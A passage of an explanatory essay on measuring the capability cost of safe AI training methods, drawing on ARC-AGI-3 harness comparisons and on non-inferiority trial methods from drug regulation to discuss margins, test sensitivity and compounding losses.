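The advantage also shrank as models grew. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested. At that size, a model trained with the Muon optimiser averaged 66.98 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 67.15 per cent for one trained with AdamW. A safe method's tax could also grow or shrink with model size, so a comparison between small models is weak evidence about large ones.

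Careful researchers can disagree about which method is better. A study by Semenov and colleagues, from about the same time, found that two other optimisers beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think this is mainly because Semenov's team processed much less data in each training step in its most heavily tuned experiments, which suited its smaller set of chips. So a method may be competitive on one developer's hardware but not on another developer's.

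Unequal tuning can favour either the safe method or the baseline. The MONA team tuned neither of its methods for the best result, which treats them alike but doesn't show which would gain more from tuning.

Trying more settings also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose every setting is equally good, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 5 runs will score about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 2.8. A method with 20 tries would therefore appear about 1 point better than an identical method with 5. Researchers can avoid this by giving both methods the same number of tries, then running the winning settings again and reporting only the new scores.

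### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides an extreme example of the effect of elicitation. It is a set of simple games that a player must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. To play, a model needs a harness, software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

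Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. The table compares the harnesses at the same level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The Provider Adapter's higher scores did not require a larger budget. At maximum effort, its run cost about $17,300, while the Standard harness run cost about $26,100. Matching the two sides' compute would therefore not have made up for a difference in harness.

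OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

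OpenAI recommends comparing models with these settings because they match its own products. It has a commercial interest in the higher score, but customers who use those products would also want to know that score. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because the harness gives every model the same simple interface, but ARC Prize now reports both results.

A comparison that mixes the two harnesses is hard to defend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead falls from 92.1 points to 54.9.

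For safe training, running both models in both harnesses usually makes sense. If the safe model is 3 points behind in each, the choice of harness hardly matters. If it is 20 points behind in one and level in the other, the safety training may have affected how the model uses its memory.

An exception is when the safe method itself restricts the harness. Suppose a developer allows a model to remember only notes that people can read. The restricted memory is then part of the safe method, and the baseline should keep its full memory, because restricting both would hide how much performance the safe method loses. Astra's 35.9-point difference at maximum effort suggests that such a restriction could lower performance substantially. However, ARC Prize did not design the Standard harness as a safety measure, and a developer could probably build a better system of readable notes.

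### How many months behind?

Developers often think of their lead over rivals in months, so it can help to convert a loss of performance into time:

**delay in months = 12 × points lost / points the frontier gains per year**

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. If the best score rises by about 15 points a year, a safe method that loses 5 points puts a developer about four months behind. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same loss would put the developer only about two months behind, although rivals would make more progress in each month.

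This delay adds to the time-to-deployment tax. If the alignment work also takes three months, the safe system will reach users about seven months after a rival first had an equally capable unaligned one.

Comparisons also go out of date as the frontier moves. Suppose a safe system scores 145 on the index when the best unsafe one scores 150. A year later, the best unsafe system scores 165. If the developer keeps its old system, it is now 20 points behind, or 16 months at that rate. If it trains a new system by the safe method and again loses 5 points, it is only four months behind. The original comparison is correct for the first year, but it can't show whether the method will lose 5 points again.

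The same loss in points can also be a very different share of a newer model's score. OpenAI reports that, with the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Astra then scored 62.7 per cent. A safety method that lowered scores by 5 percentage points would have removed nearly two-thirds of Sol's score but only 8 per cent of Astra's. Testing it on GPT-5.5 could not have shown the full loss, because that model had less than a point to lose.

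### How small a loss is small enough

An experiment may find no statistically significant loss from a safe method only because it was too small to detect one. People often wrongly conclude from such a result that the method causes no loss. Medical regulators face the same problem when a company compares a new drug with an established one. If the company only needs to show that its drug is not much worse, it uses a non-inferiority test.

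FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how such trials work in the United States. Before the trial, the company sets a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness it will accept. The test assumes that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least that margin. To reject this assumption, the company needs a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data) that excludes losses that large.

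For a safe method, let *d* be its score minus the baseline's, SE the standard error of that difference and Δ the margin. The safe method passes if

**d − 1.96 × SE > −Δ**

Suppose the safe method scores 1.0 point lower and the standard error is 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.4 to 1.4 points. It includes zero, so the loss isn't statistically significant, but it also includes losses of more than 2 points, so the experiment has not shown that the method is within a 2-point margin. The table gives this result and three others.

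| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.2 | −3.4 to 1.4 | No | No |
| −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 | 0.4 | −3.8 to −2.2 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.9 to 2.9 | No | Yes |

In the second row, the safe method is almost certainly worse than the baseline, but by an amount the developer has already decided to accept.

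The August 2026 study of automated researchers reversed the burden of proof used in a non-inferiority test. At least five of the methods it accepted would have failed such a test with a 5-point margin because of their losses on following instructions.

Passing such a test can require many questions. If both models get about 80 per cent right, and their results are independent, each needs about 2,200 questions for a standard error of 1.2 points on the difference between them. Narrowing the confidence interval to 1 point on either side takes about 12,300 questions each. Even then, a method that is truly 1 point behind would pass with a 2-point margin only about half the time. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

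*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* suggests that some drug trials may have used wide margins to avoid the time and cost of a larger trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises against this in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If a trial of a practical size cannot rule out an important loss, the agency recommends admitting that instead of choosing a margin the trial can meet. It also strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the results are in. Otherwise, a researcher who has seen an interval that reaches −3.4 could choose a margin of 4 points so that the result passes.

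### Where the margin comes from

The FDA gives a worked example with warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Six earlier trials had compared it with a placebo. A cautious reading of the combined results was that warfarin reduced the risk to 0.527 times the placebo risk. A new drug that did nothing would therefore have 1/0.527, or 1.898, times the risk of warfarin, so the margin could not be larger than that. To make sure that the new drug preserved at least half of warfarin's benefit, measured on a logarithmic scale, the margin became

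**√1.898 = 1.378**

In the trial, patients on the new drug, ximelagatran, had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not significant. But it also extends beyond both 1.378 and 1.898, so the trial did not even establish that the new drug was better than a placebo.

The model's score before training is the equivalent of the placebo in a drug trial. If ordinary training raises that score from 80 to 84, a 5-point margin is too wide, because a safe method that taught the model nothing could still pass with a score of 80.

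But preserving half of the gain is not always enough. If ordinary training raises the score from 20 to 90, a safe method could preserve half of the gain and still be 35 points behind, which few customers would accept. EMA makes the same point about drugs with large effects, and says a margin for comparing two treatments needs a clinical justification.

A developer could justify the margin by the expected cost of using the unsafe system. If it expects to lose *L* by using that system and values each point of capability at *v*, it can accept a capability shortfall of up to *L*/*v* points. If *L* is $6 million and *v* is $2 million, the margin should be no more than 3 points.

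Regulators disagree about whether a safer product deserves a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug causes fewer serious side effects. The European draft does not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage for advantages it only expects. If the company demonstrates those advantages in the trial, regulators can then weigh them against any loss of effectiveness.

The European approach seems better suited to safe training, where the expected benefit often rests on theory. In medicine, such benefits have sometimes failed to appear. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes dissolving artery scaffolds that were supposed to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents. It warns that expected benefits may be absent, or that the new treatment may even perform worse. But the European approach puts methods designed to prevent failures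 that nobody can yet measure at a disadvantage. A developer might reasonably accept a larger loss for one of these methods, as long as it says that it has not demonstrated the protection it expects in return.

### Tests that cannot see a difference

Careless work can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas in most experiments it makes it harder to find the effect the researchers hope for. The FDA warns that poor measurement, missing data and patients who don't take their assigned drug can make two treatments look more alike than they are. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 per cent of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 per cent to as much as 8 or 10 per cent.

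An AI test that is too easy can understate how far a safe model lags behind the baseline. Suppose the safe model scores 6 points below the baseline model on hard questions, but half of the test is easy questions that both models always get right. The gap on the whole test is then only 3 points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 whether it reasoned at length or not at all, so a safety method that badly damaged its reasoning might hardly change its score.

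AI researchers can check more easily than doctors whether a test can detect a real difference. EMA describes a trial with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo as scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients would go without an effective treatment. AI researchers can add a third model without this ethical problem, using one they know is worse, such as the model before training. If the test can't distinguish that model from the baseline, a small gap between the baseline and the safe method is little evidence that the two perform similarly.

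### Small losses that add up

Several losses that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. Medical researchers call this biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard that researchers test the next treatment against.

Suppose the baseline scores 90, and developers adopt four safe methods in turn, each truly 1.5 points worse than the last. They compare each method only with its predecessor, using a 2-point margin. With a standard error of 0.2, a typical interval runs from −1.9 to −1.1, so every method passes. The fourth scores 84, which is 6 points behind the original baseline. That is three times the margin, or nearly five months of progress at 15 index points a year.

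Compute taxes compound. If four successive methods each need 10 per cent more compute than the last, the total rises by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, which is a 46 per cent tax.

The same thing can happen when a developer combines safety measures instead of replacing them. Refusal training, a restriction on memory and a penalty for reward hacking might each lower performance by less than 2 points when added to the existing system. The developer should also compare the complete system with one that has none of them. The total loss could be smaller than the sum of the individual losses if the measures affect the same tasks, or larger if they interfere with each other.

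The usual remedy in medicine is to keep taking the first comparison into account. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins on the original drug's trials against a placebo as well as on the latest comparison between two drugs. In the example above, comparing the second safe method directly with the original baseline would have ruled it out, because it was already 3 points behind.

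But the original baseline can become outdated too. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. Early trials showed that they reduced deaths from heart failure, but doctors have since added other drugs to the standard treatment, so nobody can be sure that the benefit is still as large. Similarly, a training step that once added 10 points might add only 3 to a newer model that has already learned most of what the step teaches. A 5-point margin, chosen to preserve half of the original gain, would then be larger than the entire gain.

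Developers therefore need a current baseline as well as the original one. If ordinary training has improved from 90 to 94 while the four safe methods slipped to 84, the real shortfall is 10 points, not the 6 measured against the original baseline. Doctors often cannot ethically repeat the old placebo trials, but a developer can usually train a new model with the best ordinary method and test it alongside the safe one. For the largest models, training both could nearly double the cost, so the developer may have to compare smaller models and accept more uncertainty about the result.
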